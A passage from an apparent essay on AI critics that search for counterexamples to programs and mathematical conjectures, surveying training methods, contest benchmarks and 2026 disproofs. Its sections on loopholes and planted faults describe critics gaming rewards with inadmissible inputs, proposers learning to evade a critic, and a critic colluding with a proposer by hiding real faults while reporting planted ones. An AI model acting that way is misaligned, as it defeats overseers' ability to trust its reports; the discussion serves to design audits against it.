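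As the critic improves, the original faulty programs become too easy. When the critic writes a test that exposes a program's bug, ATGen has GPT-4o-mini write more solutions to the same problem and looks for one that passes the critic's test but fails a human-written test. That program replaces the old one in the training data. Li and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4o-mini to insert bugs deliberately, although that is cheaper, because they worried that the critic would learn to recognise artificial bugs instead of the mistakes that models actually make.

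The larger critic produced a correct test that exposed the fault in 37.0% of the 911 test programs. The same model did so for 14.4% before training, GPT-4-turbo for 23.4%, and UTGen, an earlier critic trained to imitate a fixed set of examples, for 16.2%. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The critic reached 34.0% without the adversarial loop that supplies harder programs, so the loop helped it expose faults in about 27 more programs.

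On the hardest third of the programs, the trained critic found 21.1% of the faults and GPT-4-turbo found 20.1%, a difference of about three programs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ATGen, because Li and colleagues defined "hard" by what the 7-billion-parameter model failed to find before training. Training nearly tripled that model's detection rate on this group, from 7.6% to 21.1%.

Many of the critic's misses came from predicting the wrong output. Li and colleagues trained one version with a reward for inputs that make the program fail, whether or not the critic's predicted output was right. Its inputs exposed the fault in 62.6% of cases, but it also gave the correct output in only 30.1%. A judge who could get the correct output elsewhere would have caught about twice as many faults with the same critic. When the reward required both, the critic chose safer inputs and predicted their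 outputs better, but the share of usable counterexamples hardly changed.

### Correct tests first, counterexamples second

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the shortage of rewards by training the critic in two stages. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 if the reference solution produces the output the critic predicted, unless the critic copied an example from the problem statement. In the second stage, the test must also make a particular wrong program fail, and a crash or timeout counts as a failure. When they used the second reward from the start, the critic received almost no reward for many training steps.

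One model plays both proposer and critic. As proposer, it writes programs that are scored on the dataset's tests. The critic's tasks come from a store of these recent programs. In the second stage, the store accepts only programs that run but fail at least one of the dataset's tests, so the critic practises on the model's current mistakes. Xu and colleagues took the problems from a collection called TACO, which they cut from 25,433 to 6,318 by keeping only those with at least 50 tests and a submitted solution that passes them all. They switched stages when about 75% of the critic's tests were correct, which took 200 training steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 for one with 7 billion.

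The critic was measured by how well its tests pick out a correct program. The model writes 16 programs for a problem, produces one test for each, runs every program on all 16 tests, and submits the program that passes the most. On 1,000 TACO problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% with a single attempt and 35.4% with this selection. When a separate model trained to rate answers chose the program instead, 31.1% were solved. A model trained on a fixed set of verified programs and counterexamples written by a larger model solved 18.9% with a single attempt and 27.3% when its own tests were used for selection.

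Better programs alone do not explain the gain. When Xu and colleagues trained the smaller model only on programming, selecting programs with its own tests raised its score from 11.2% to just 11.9%. Training it only on writing tests made it worse at programming but much better at selection, which raised its score from 7.9% to 15.4%. The second training stage also helped. When the 7-billion-parameter model already had one public test per problem to select with, adding its own tests gained 3.1 percentage points after both stages but only 0.9 after the first stage alone.

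Selecting the program that passes most tests is a vote, and no single failed test in it is a decisive refutation, because the critic may have predicted the wrong output. Xu and colleagues derive a condition under which the vote works. Let α be the probability that a test has a wrong expected output, and δ the probability that a test correctly exposes a given wrong program, taking whichever wrong program is hardest to expose. With N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests, the probability of selecting a wrong program is at most

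(N − 1) · e^(−K(δ − α)²/2).

More tests therefore help only if δ exceeds α. The bound is also loose. With 16 programs, δ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, it takes 286 tests to bring the bound below 5%. With the 16 tests of the main experiment, the bound is about 11, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The evidence for the method is in the measured scores, which rose by only about one more point on TACO when the larger model wrote four tests per program instead of one.

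### Solvita's Hacker

*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a memory that selects the critic's line of attack. The critic, called the Hacker, examines a program and predicts what kind of bug it has. It then tries unusual cases, inputs of the maximum permitted size, or inputs designed to make programs that rely on hashing fail. If one kind of attack fails, it tries another, for up to three rounds by default. If none succeeds, it labels the program safe. Its reward combines the share of inputs that a validator accepts, the share of accepted inputs that break the program, and the severity of the failures, minus a penalty if the Hacker's own code does not compile.

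On programs whose correctness was already known, the Hacker running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 85.2% of the wrong ones and 8.2% of the correct ones. Together with the Oracle, a component that builds and checks an ordinary test suite, it rejected 90.6% of the wrong programs and 4.6% of the correct ones. Even a low rate of false rejections matters when most programs are correct. If 100 out of 1,000 programs are wrong, the combined system rejects about 91 of them along with 41 correct ones. Nearly a third of its rejections are then mistakes, so a judge still has reason to check each counterexample.

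### When there is nothing to find

Under the simple reward R, a critic earns no reward when it examines a correct program, whatever it does. In the second stage of Xu and colleagues' method, the critic examines only wrong programs, so it gains nothing by recognising a correct one. If the critic must always give a counterexample, it will give a false one when the proposal is correct.

One remedy is to reward the critic for reporting "no counterexample" when the program is known to be correct. If this reward is as large as the reward for finding a counterexample, the critic can learn not to search. Suppose each reward is 1, half the training programs are correct, and the critic can't yet tell which. It would average 0.5 by always reporting "no counterexample", but only about 0.19 by always proposing a counterexample, assuming it matches ATGen's 37% success rate on the faulty programs.

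Penalizing false counterexamples works better. Suppose the critic earns 1 for a valid counterexample, loses c for a false one, and gets 0 for staying silent. A counterexample with probability q of being valid has an expected reward of q − c(1 − q), which is positive when q > c/(1 + c). With c = ¼, the critic does best to report any counterexample that has more than a 20% chance of being valid. The penalty can reflect how much of the judge's time a false report wastes. If a machine can check reports with almost no time or compute, no penalty is needed, and the critic can submit its best attempt every time.

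### Loopholes and habits

A critic can also earn rewards with inadmissible cases. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a non-empty list. On an empty list, the reference solution returns 0 and the proposer's program crashes. If the critic submits the empty list and predicts 0, the case passes every check except admissibility. Neither ATGen's reward nor Xu and colleagues' has a term for admissibility, and Xu and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that all inputs are valid. A critic trained on such a reward may learn to look for gaps in the problem statement, where two correct programs can give different outputs. Solvita uses a validator, but a language model writes it, so an error in the validator would repeatedly reward the same inadmissible inputs.

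Training the proposer against the critic creates another problem, because the proposer may learn to handle only the inputs the critic tends to try. Suppose the critic always tests the larger-number program with numbers below 100. A program that compares its inputs when both are below 100, and otherwise returns `a`, would pass every test and earn the proposer a perfect score, so the fault would go unnoticed. CEGIS prevents this because its verifier searches exhaustively, but a trained critic offers no such protection.

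Xu and colleagues avoid the problem during training by scoring the proposer only on the dataset's tests. ATGen, however, trained a proposer on its critic's tests, and on two benchmarks this proposer outperformed those trained on tests from UTGen or the untrained model. This suggests that the critic's tests taught some real programming skill. It doesn't show how the critic would fare against a proposer trained for a long time with a strong incentive to evade it. In ATGen's adversarial loop, GPT-4o-mini never learns to evade the critic. The loop only keeps programs with ordinary mistakes that the critic happens to miss, and these soon run short. Raising the limit from 10 attempts to 30 increased the share of such programs from 17.1% to just 23.7%.

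### Planted faults

An auditor can measure how often a critic finds errors by inserting some with known counterexamples into proposals and counting how many the critic exposes. If it exposes 90 of 100, its detection rate on errors of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%.

The critic's detection rate determines how strongly its failure to find a counterexample supports a proposal. Suppose one proposal in ten is faulty and the judge catches every false counterexample. If the critic detects 90% of faults, about 1.1% of the proposals it passes are faulty. If it detects 37%, the figure is 6.5%, about a third lower than the original 10%.

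Planting faults also gives an estimate of how many real faults remain. If a critic exposes 18 of 20 planted faults and 9 real ones, the auditor can infer that there were about 10 real faults and one remains. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is often wrong. ATGen's critic exposed 51% of the faults in the easiest third of its test programs and 21% in the hardest third. An auditor who planted easy faults would badly overestimate the critic's ability to find hard ones.

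The auditor also has to make sure that each planted fault makes the program wrong. A common way to create faults is to make small mechanical changes to a correct program, such as replacing ≤ with <. In the program "if a ≤ b return b, otherwise return a", that change affects which branch runs only when a equals b, and then both branches return the same number, so a critic that finds no counterexample is right.

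ATGen's test programs contain mistakes that models made on their own, which avoids artificial faults. But the sample could include only programs already known to be wrong, so it lacked faults that no existing test had exposed, which are the ones a judge most needs a critic to find.

A critic may also withhold faults it has found. For example, it might be a copy of the proposer, and training might have given both a tendency to protect each other's work. Even without such a tendency, a model used in both roles may misread a problem in the same way when it writes the program and when it predicts the correct output. ATGen, the two-stage method and Solvita measure only whether a critic finds faults under test conditions. A critic that can recognise planted faults can achieve an excellent detection rate by reporting all of them, and still conceal a real one.

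The auditor can make this harder by mixing planted faults into ordinary work, in the same style and at the same rate as real ones. The auditor can also use a second critic from a different developer. If it exposes a real fault that the first critic did not report, the auditor can plant several similar faults and see whether the first critic finds them. Repeated failure would suggest that it lacks the ability. If it finds nearly all of them, the auditor has reason to ask why it did not report the original fault, though a single miss could still be chance.

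## Experiments on programs, where a counterexample can be run

Researchers can use programming contests to measure how often critics find counterexamples. Each problem comes with submitted programs, many of them wrong, and a solution that the organisers trust, so a machine can check every proposed counterexample. Some contest sites also let users "hack" each other's programs by submitting an input that makes an accepted program fail. These sites therefore have records of errors that the official tests missed and a person later found.

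### REFUTE

In February 2025, Sinha and colleagues published REFUTE, a set of 324 incorrect programs from contests on the site Codeforces. They began with 647 problems and dropped 152 that accept several correct outputs or need an interactive grader. They dropped another 92 rated below 1200 in difficulty, where mistakes tend to be trivial. For each of the remaining 403 problems, they chose a wrong program that looked hard to refute. They preferred programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before someone submitted an input that broke them, then programs that had passed many tests before failing.

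They then removed 58 programs that random testing could break within a minute. They removed 21 more whose authors had deliberately added code, perhaps as bait for hackers, that gives a wrong output when one unlikely constant appears in the input. These 21 resemble the record-sorting program with a hidden trigger, except that anyone reading the code can see the constant.

The critic received the problem statement and the wrong program, and had to write a script that prints a failing input. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, succeeded on 8.6% of the programs, or 8.9% when the prompt included three worked examples. It did no better when it could run code before answering.

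Sinha and colleagues compared this with 48.7%, the share of the problems that o3-mini should have been able to solve. They calculated that share, rather than measuring it, from the model's reported contest rating of 2130 and the rating of each problem. They used the standard formula, which gives a contestant an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own.

Sinha and colleagues chose programs with subtle errors, so the comparison does not show that refuting a program is generally harder than solving the problem, and the 9% rate is a poor guide to how often o3-mini would refute a typical wrong program. There is better evidence that not knowing the right answer was not the main obstacle, at least for this model and these programs. When o3-mini was also given the correct solution, its success rate rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%, or about two more programs.

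### Solving and refuting, both measured

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, measured both abilities on the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese contest site. Their benchmark, UOJ-Bench, has 672 problems to solve and two sets of faulty programs to refute. The easier set has 479 programs that fail the site's standard tests. The harder set has 1,046 programs that passed those tests before a user hacked them with a counterexample. By their count, only 42 of REFUTE's programs are of the harder kind. The table gives success rates for a single attempt.

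| Model | Problems solved | Easier programs broken | Harder programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.8% | 61.4% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 51.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 12.1% | 9.0% |

All eight entries in the comparison, including these four models, broke programs more often than they solved problems. This is the reverse of the REFUTE result, but it doesn't show that refuting is generally easier either. The 672 problems include every original UOJ contest problem, many of them extremely difficult, while the harder attack set includes up to ten programs per problem. UOJ-Bench also counts programs that crash or run too slowly, which REFUTE excluded. The relative difficulty of solving and refuting evidently depends on which problems and errors the researchers select.

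Repeated attempts helped a great deal. Xu, Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview up to 100 attempts at each of 100 programs from the harder set, and it found counterexamples for 93 of the programs. The remaining programs mostly had errors that only a very specific input could trigger, or used random choices that made failures hard to force. Telling a model why its last attempt had failed gave little advantage over letting it start over. Repetition on this scale is practical only because a machine checks every attempt. A judge checking by hand would spend most of the time on failed attempts.

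### CodeHacker

In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a critic that runs the suspect program on small probes, forms a theory of what is wrong, and then writes code to generate a failing input. An attack succeeds only if a validator accepts the input, the standard solution handles it correctly, and the target program gives a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds the time or memory limit. The standard solution also supplies the expected output, so the critic, unlike ATGen's, does not have to predict it.

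CodeHacker broke 64.8% of its targets with DeepSeek V3.2 as the underlying model, 51.4% with GPT-5 mini, 35.7% with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash and 23.6% with Qwen3-32B. Switching off DeepSeek's extended reasoning lowered CodeHacker's rate with that model to 23.8%.

Every target was already known to be faulty. Shi and colleagues selected programs that an existing collection of tests had accepted but the official tests had rejected. The success rates therefore measure how often the critic finds an error when one exists, not how it treats a correct program.

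### Verdicts compared with counterexamples

A test of how critics treat correct programs needs both correct and incorrect ones. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, assembled 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). People wrote some of the programs and language models wrote the rest, and a third of the 900 had passed the official tests. The critic had to state whether each program was correct and, if not, provide code that generates a failing input. It could not see the official tests or the reference solution.

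Of the 630 harder programs, 210 were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected about 41 of these (20%), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly rejected about 32%.

Suppose the judge instead rejects a program only when the critic's input is admissible and makes the program fail. If the validator and reference solution are right, the judge can't reject a correct program. Requiring a working counterexample would also let through only a few more faulty programs. GPT-5.5 submitted an attack on 96.1% of the faulty programs, and its attacks broke 92.0% of them. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 89.9% and 87.6%.

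A critic can produce a working counterexample without understanding the error. Deng and colleagues also trained their own critic, ARBITER, and three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of its written diagnoses. They judged 65 incorrect, and in 37 of those ARBITER reported a fault in a program with full marks without giving a valid counterexample. Among diagnoses that came with a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct ones and 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. In that 10.3%, the judge would be right to reject the program but could waste time repairing the wrong part.

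### Programs that nobody knew were wrong

In oversight, the judge doesn't know in advance which proposals are faulty. To approximate this, Xu, Zhou and colleagues collected 5,060 UOJ programs that still had full marks and no known failure. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, attacked each one repeatedly and broke more than 10% of them. The researchers took more programs from problems with many past hacks, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole site. But it shows that a critic can find errors that both the official tests and the site's users had missed.

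ARBITER found such an error in a program that had received full marks in a USACO contest. The task was to construct a list of numbers in which certain stretches have a given minimum or maximum, or to print −1 if no such list exists. The program stored each required minimum and used 0 to mean "no requirement here", but 0 was also a permitted minimum. ARBITER gave the program an input that required a list of one number whose minimum is 0. The program printed −1, although the list containing just 0 meets the requirement. A judge can confirm this refutation from the problem statement, without a reference solution.

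A second USACO program gave correct answers but contained a loop whose running time grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical entries. ARBITER made all 200,000 entries identical, so the program took 40 billion steps and exceeded the time limit. To confirm this failure, the judge has to run the program under the contest's conditions, because whether it finishes in time depends on the machine.

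Xu, Zhou and colleagues estimate that attacking each program separately with heavy repeated sampling costs about $1. UOJ receives roughly 100,000 submissions a year, so attacking them all this way would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging.

Specialised critics may narrow this gap. Deng and colleagues estimate that generating the text of one review costs $0.29 with GPT-5.5 and $0.0045 with the much smaller ARBITER. 100,000 ARBITER reviews would therefore cost about $450, excluding the cost of reading the programs and running tests. However, a single ARBITER review broke 50.7% of the harder UOJ programs, compared with 77.0% for GPT-5.5.

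### The AtCoder audit

It takes less work to have the critic write one set of tests for a problem and run every submitted program on it. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, used this approach to audit the official tests of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They used 106 problems with a single correct output for each input, and up to 200 accepted programs per problem, for a total of 20,375 programs.

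Five coding agents, which are language models that can run code and use files, wrote the tests. They included OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent saw the problem statement and one accepted solution, but not the official tests or any other program under audit. The researchers kept at most 50 inputs per problem from each agent.

This arrangement helps when the judge does not trust the critic, because a critic that never sees a program cannot recognise it and choose to let it pass. The critic could still write weak tests, or avoid the kinds of input it expects the proposer to mishandle.

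A program that disagreed with the expected output was only a suspect. Xie and colleagues certified it as faulty through a series of checks:

1. Eight accepted solutions ran on the input, and their majority answer became the reference answer.
2. A validator checked that the input was admissible. A language model had written the validator from the problem statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would later judge. The validator also had to accept every official test and reject an empty input before the researchers used it.
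3. The suspect program ran again on the same machine set-up, to confirm that the failure recurred.
4. In disputed cases, a brute-force program, which tries every possibility and is slow but simple, settled the correct answer.

The table traces Codex's findings through the audit.

| Stage | Programs |
|---|---|
| Failed Codex's tests, with no matching failure on the official tests | 746 |
| Official tests had caught them for running too slowly | −10 |
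| Failure did not recur | −7 |
| Reference answer was wrong | −125 |
| Outputs differed only within the permitted rounding error | −15 |
| Certified as faulty | 589 |

The 589 certified programs are 2.9% of those audited and cover 74 of the 106 problems. Of these programs, 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed. As a further check, Xie and colleagues had new solutions to the problems written without access to the earlier reference answers. None of the new answers contradicted the audit.

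The other four agents certified between 514 and 597 programs each. Together the five certified 906 different programs, 317 of which Codex missed. Different critics evidently miss different errors, so a judge benefits from using several. People reviewed a sample of 203 certified findings and overturned none, so the rate of false findings is below about 1.9% with 95% confidence.

Overall, the official tests caught slightly more errors than the agents' tests. Xie and colleagues ran both on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected. Leaving timeouts aside, the official tests caught 93.6% of the errors, and the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. Random tests, with the same limit on the number of inputs, caught 10.9 percentage points fewer than the official tests. Codex's tests missed 1,136 rejected programs that the official tests caught. The agents are most useful as a second check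 because their tests and the official tests miss different errors.

### Inadmissible cases

Across the five agents, Xie and colleagues certified 906 programs and dropped 1,094 because every input that made them fail was inadmissible. None of Codex's findings failed this check. A judge who skipped it would have condemned more than half of these programs on invalid evidence.

When the same tests run on every program, one invalid input can make many correct programs look wrong. Suppose a problem asks for an order in which to carry out tasks, and guarantees that no task depends on itself, directly or through others. If a test contains two tasks that depend on each other, no valid order exists, and accepted programs may crash or print nonsense because they didn't need to handle that case.

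The test sets that researchers use to train and evaluate models have the same defect. Shi and colleagues built stricter validators for 2,000 problems and found that only 71.4% of the tests in CodeContests were admissible, compared with 81.8% in TACO and 99.7% in CodeContests+. On problems that accept several answers, removing the inadmissible tests from CodeContests+ lowered the share of wrong programs it caught from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few of those programs had failed only on inadmissible tests.

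A validator can be harder to write than the program whose inputs it checks. If a problem requires the input to be a network with a route that visits every point exactly once, the validator has to establish that such a route exists, and no efficient method for this is known. Shi and colleagues needed human experts to write or repair the checking software in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems. A validator that is too strict discards real counterexamples, while one that is too lenient lets a critic refute correct programs with invalid inputs.

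Newer models break the input rules less often. Without feedback from running code, DeepSeek-R1 produced 45 inadmissible inputs on REFUTE's 324 programs. On the harder UOJ programs, about 1% of the inputs that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 generated were inadmissible, compared with about 10% for GPT-OSS-120B.

### Wrong reference answers

The 125 findings that Xie and colleagues withdrew from Codex's audit involved a different error. The inputs were admissible, but the eight reference solutions had produced the wrong answer. The researchers discovered this by running 80 accepted programs on each disputed input, where most gave the same answer as the suspected program. All but two of the withdrawals came from a single problem.

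Using eight solutions should protect against an occasional faulty one. If accepted programs were faulty independently of each other, at the audited rate of 2.9%, five or more of the eight would be faulty on about one problem in a million. But programs for the same problem can share a mistake, especially one the official tests don't expose. The audit takes its reference answers from accepted programs, even though it exists because such programs can be wrong. When one set of tests appears to refute 123 of 200 accepted programs for a problem, the judge should suspect the reference answer first.

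A larger vote can still pick the wrong answer. In a second experiment, on Codeforces problems published after the agent's training data ended, Xie and colleagues took the reference answer from three human solutions and compared it with the answers of programs written by language models. On 15 of 1,795 inputs, the most popular alternative among the models' programs received more votes than the reference answer. The reference answer was right all 15 times, and the alternative won the vote because several of the models' programs had made the same mistake. A judge who settled disputes by polling AI systems would have replaced 15 correct answers with wrong ones.

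The risk of a false counterexample is greatest when the critic writes the reference answer itself. Sinha and colleagues asked models to write a random input generator and a simple brute-force solution, then search for an input on which that solution disagreed with the suspect program. On average, 35% of the searches ended in a false counterexample. About one in seven of these was an inadmissible input, and the rest came from errors in the brute-force solution. For o3-mini, faulty brute-force solutions produced false counterexamples for 32% of the programs, while the search found genuine ones for 8.3%, so a judge who accepted every disagreement it reported would have been wrong about four times out of five. When DeepSeek-V3 could use the organisers' solution instead of its own, its success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%.

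### Progress since early 2025

The studies since REFUTE report much higher success rates than its 9%, but they attacked different programs under different rules, so the figures cannot be read as a trend. For example, CodeHacker allowed several attempts, and UOJ-Bench counted timeouts.

The closest comparison uses the 1,046 harder UOJ programs, which Deng and colleagues attacked again on their own copy of the judging system. In a single attempt without tools, GPT-5.5 broke 77.0% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1%. The best model in the original study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, broke 44.2%. Differences between the two set-ups probably explain little of the gain, because GPT-OSS-120B scored almost the same in both studies (20.2% in the first and 20.1% in the second).

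Some of the improvement could come from prior exposure, because UOJ publishes its users' hacks and newer models may have seen some of them in training. If models were recalling known hacks, attack rates would fall on more recent problems. Xu, Zhou and colleagues found no such fall, but they tested only the earlier models. Recall is less likely for the USACO programs, which come from 2026 contests, and GPT-5.5 broke 92.0% of the harder ones. Critics have clearly become much better at finding errors in contest programs.

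They achieved these results on tasks where people had already settled which inputs are valid and what the right answers are. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended their method to tasks without accepted solutions. When an AI system writes a program for a new purpose, the judge may have neither a validator nor a reference answer. Running the program still shows what it does on the critic's input, but not whether that input is valid or whether the output is wrong. The judge can work out both by hand for an input as small as the one-number list, but for an input with 200,000 entries, the judge has to trust other software, which may also have errors.

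## Conjectures disproved with AI in 2026

In 2026 mathematicians and AI companies announced several counterexamples to well-known conjectures. The statement of a conjecture defines what would make it false, so a judge can check a counterexample even if nobody had solved the problem before. Showing that a contest program's output is wrong, by contrast, requires a trusted solution. The easiest of the 2026 counterexamples takes a few minutes to check with pencil and paper, while the hardest depend on theorems that few mathematicians outside the field know.

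### A collision in three variables

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the previous day's World Cup final. Ott-Heinrich Keller gave the conjecture its current form in 1939, and Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 major problems.

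The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, where each output is a polynomial in the inputs. Alpöge's map turns (x, y, z) into (a, b, c):

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Nine partial derivatives describe how fast each of the three outputs changes with each of the three inputs. The Jacobian determinant combines them into one number, the factor by which the map multiplies the volume of a tiny region around a point. For this map the determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map doubles every tiny volume, and the minus sign means it also turns the region into its mirror image. Because the map never flattens a region, someone who knows a point's output and roughly where the point started can always work out exactly where it started. The conjecture makes the stronger claim that if the determinant is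 the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map undoes the first, recovering each starting point from its output alone.

Two points refute this. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y vanishes, which leaves a = −1/4, b = 0 and c = 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the outputs are:

a = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

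b = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points map to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both of them, which no function can do. As John D. Cook notes in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, this rules out any inverse, polynomial or not.

The collision counts only if the map is admissible, meaning that its determinant is constant. Checking this takes longer, since the determinant could be a polynomial of degree 18. A judge can expand it with algebra software, or calculate it at a point whose coordinates are chosen at random from a fixed list of a million numbers. If the determinant is not −2 everywhere, it equals −2 at no more than 18 in a million of these points. One random test that gives −2 is therefore strong evidence, and two leave almost no doubt. Random tests of a program give much weaker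 evidence, because a program can fail on a single input.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed both parts within a day or so in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using Isabelle, software that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. They also verified that the map sends a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point. The whole map fits into one social media post, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* credits this brevity for how quickly other mathematicians verified it.

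A judge who asked a language model would have done worse. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude's answer was that nobody had found a counterexample and the problem was still open.

The refutation covers three or more variables, because adding variables that Alpöge's map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample for every larger number. The conjecture is true for one variable, because a polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant is linear and therefore has an inverse. The two-variable case remains open, since one cannot simply drop a variable from Alpöge's map.

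Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao estimates in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

Mathematicians have since worked out where the map comes from, and Tao retells their explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Three different pairs give the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of its three factors can serve as the linear one, and this is why the map sends three points to the same point. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so the root that belongs to the linear factor can still be identified. Tao shows that three freely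 chosen numbers can describe a suitable set of such pairs, which turns the multiplication into a map like Alpöge's. He has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why this last step works.

### Three deliveries

Checking a counterexample about transport networks takes only addition, but the judge has to rule out several alternatives. Suppose a supplier sends goods from one source to several customers, either splitting each delivery over several routes or sending it whole along one route. In 1999 Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved that the supplier can turn any workable split plan into an unsplit one without increasing the load on any link by more than the size of the largest delivery. Goemans conjectured that the supplier can always do this without raising the total cost.

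*A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies in Isabelle a counterexample that Dmitry Rybin posted on X on 22 July 2026. The paper credits Rybin with the example and mentions AI assistance only for its own formal proof, so it is less clear than in Alpöge's case whether an AI model helped find the counterexample.

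The network has a source S, junctions U, V and W, and customers 1, 2 and 3, who need 15, 10 and 15 units. Nine one-way links connect them. The largest delivery is 15 units, so the limit for an unsplit plan is the split load plus 15.

| Link | Load in the split plan | Cost per unit | Limit for an unsplit plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → 1 | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| S → 2 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| S → U | 24 | 0 | 39 |
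| U → V | 14 | 0 | 29 |
| U → 3 | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| V → 1 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| V → W | 9 | 0 | 24 |
| W → 2 | 4 | 0 | 19 |
| W → 3 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

Each customer has one paid route and one free route. The split plan sends 10, 6 and 10 units over the paid routes and the rest over the free ones, at a cost of 10 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 58. In an unsplit plan, each customer served by the paid route adds exactly 30 to the cost.

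Goemans conjectured that every split plan has a suitable unsplit plan, so the judge has to rule out every unsplit plan for this network. There are only eight, because each of the three customers has two possible routes.

| Customers on routes with a charge | Load on S → U (limit 39) | Load on U → V (limit 29) | Load on V → W (limit 24) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, over | 40, over | 25, over | 0 |
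| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25, over | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 30, over | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 40, over | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| 1 and 3 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 and 3 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| All | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Every plan that respects the limits costs at least 60, so none matches the split plan's 58. Each plan that costs 30 exceeds one limit by a single unit, so this network would not refute a conjecture that allowed 16 extra units on a link instead of 15.

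### An infinite family of point sets

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has almost 2n such pairs, and a finer grid can have more. If neighbouring points are 1/√65 apart, a point well inside the grid is at distance 1 from 16 others, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways to obtain counts that grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, no set of n points has more than n^(1+ε) such pairs once n is large enough.

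Disproving the unit distance conjecture requires fixing one value of ε and describing an infinite sequence of ever larger point sets that all exceed the bound. A single set isn't enough, because the conjecture applies only once n is "large enough" and doesn't specify how large. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found such a sequence. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a simplified proof that they checked themselves.

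Their proof starts from a lattice, a regular arrangement of points like the grid, in a space where each point has f complex coordinates. The lattice contains many vectors whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. If two lattice points differ by such a vector, their first coordinates are at distance 1. A complex number describes a point in the plane, so keeping only the first coordinate of each lattice point gives a planar set with many pairs at distance 1.

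The proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region. The number of points n is at most A^f, and the number of pairs at distance 1 is at least ½B^f, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. As f grows, the number of pairs therefore grows at least as fast as n to the power log B / log A, which is greater than 1. It is hard to find lattices for which A and B stay fixed as f grows. The model built them from number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions, and used a theorem Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s.

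With the simple parameters that Alon and colleagues chose, the exponent 1 + ε is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. n^(1+ε) then exceeds the 2n pairs of an ordinary grid only when the number of points, n, has more than 10³⁶ digits. Nobody could draw such a set or count its pairs, so a judge has to follow the proof.

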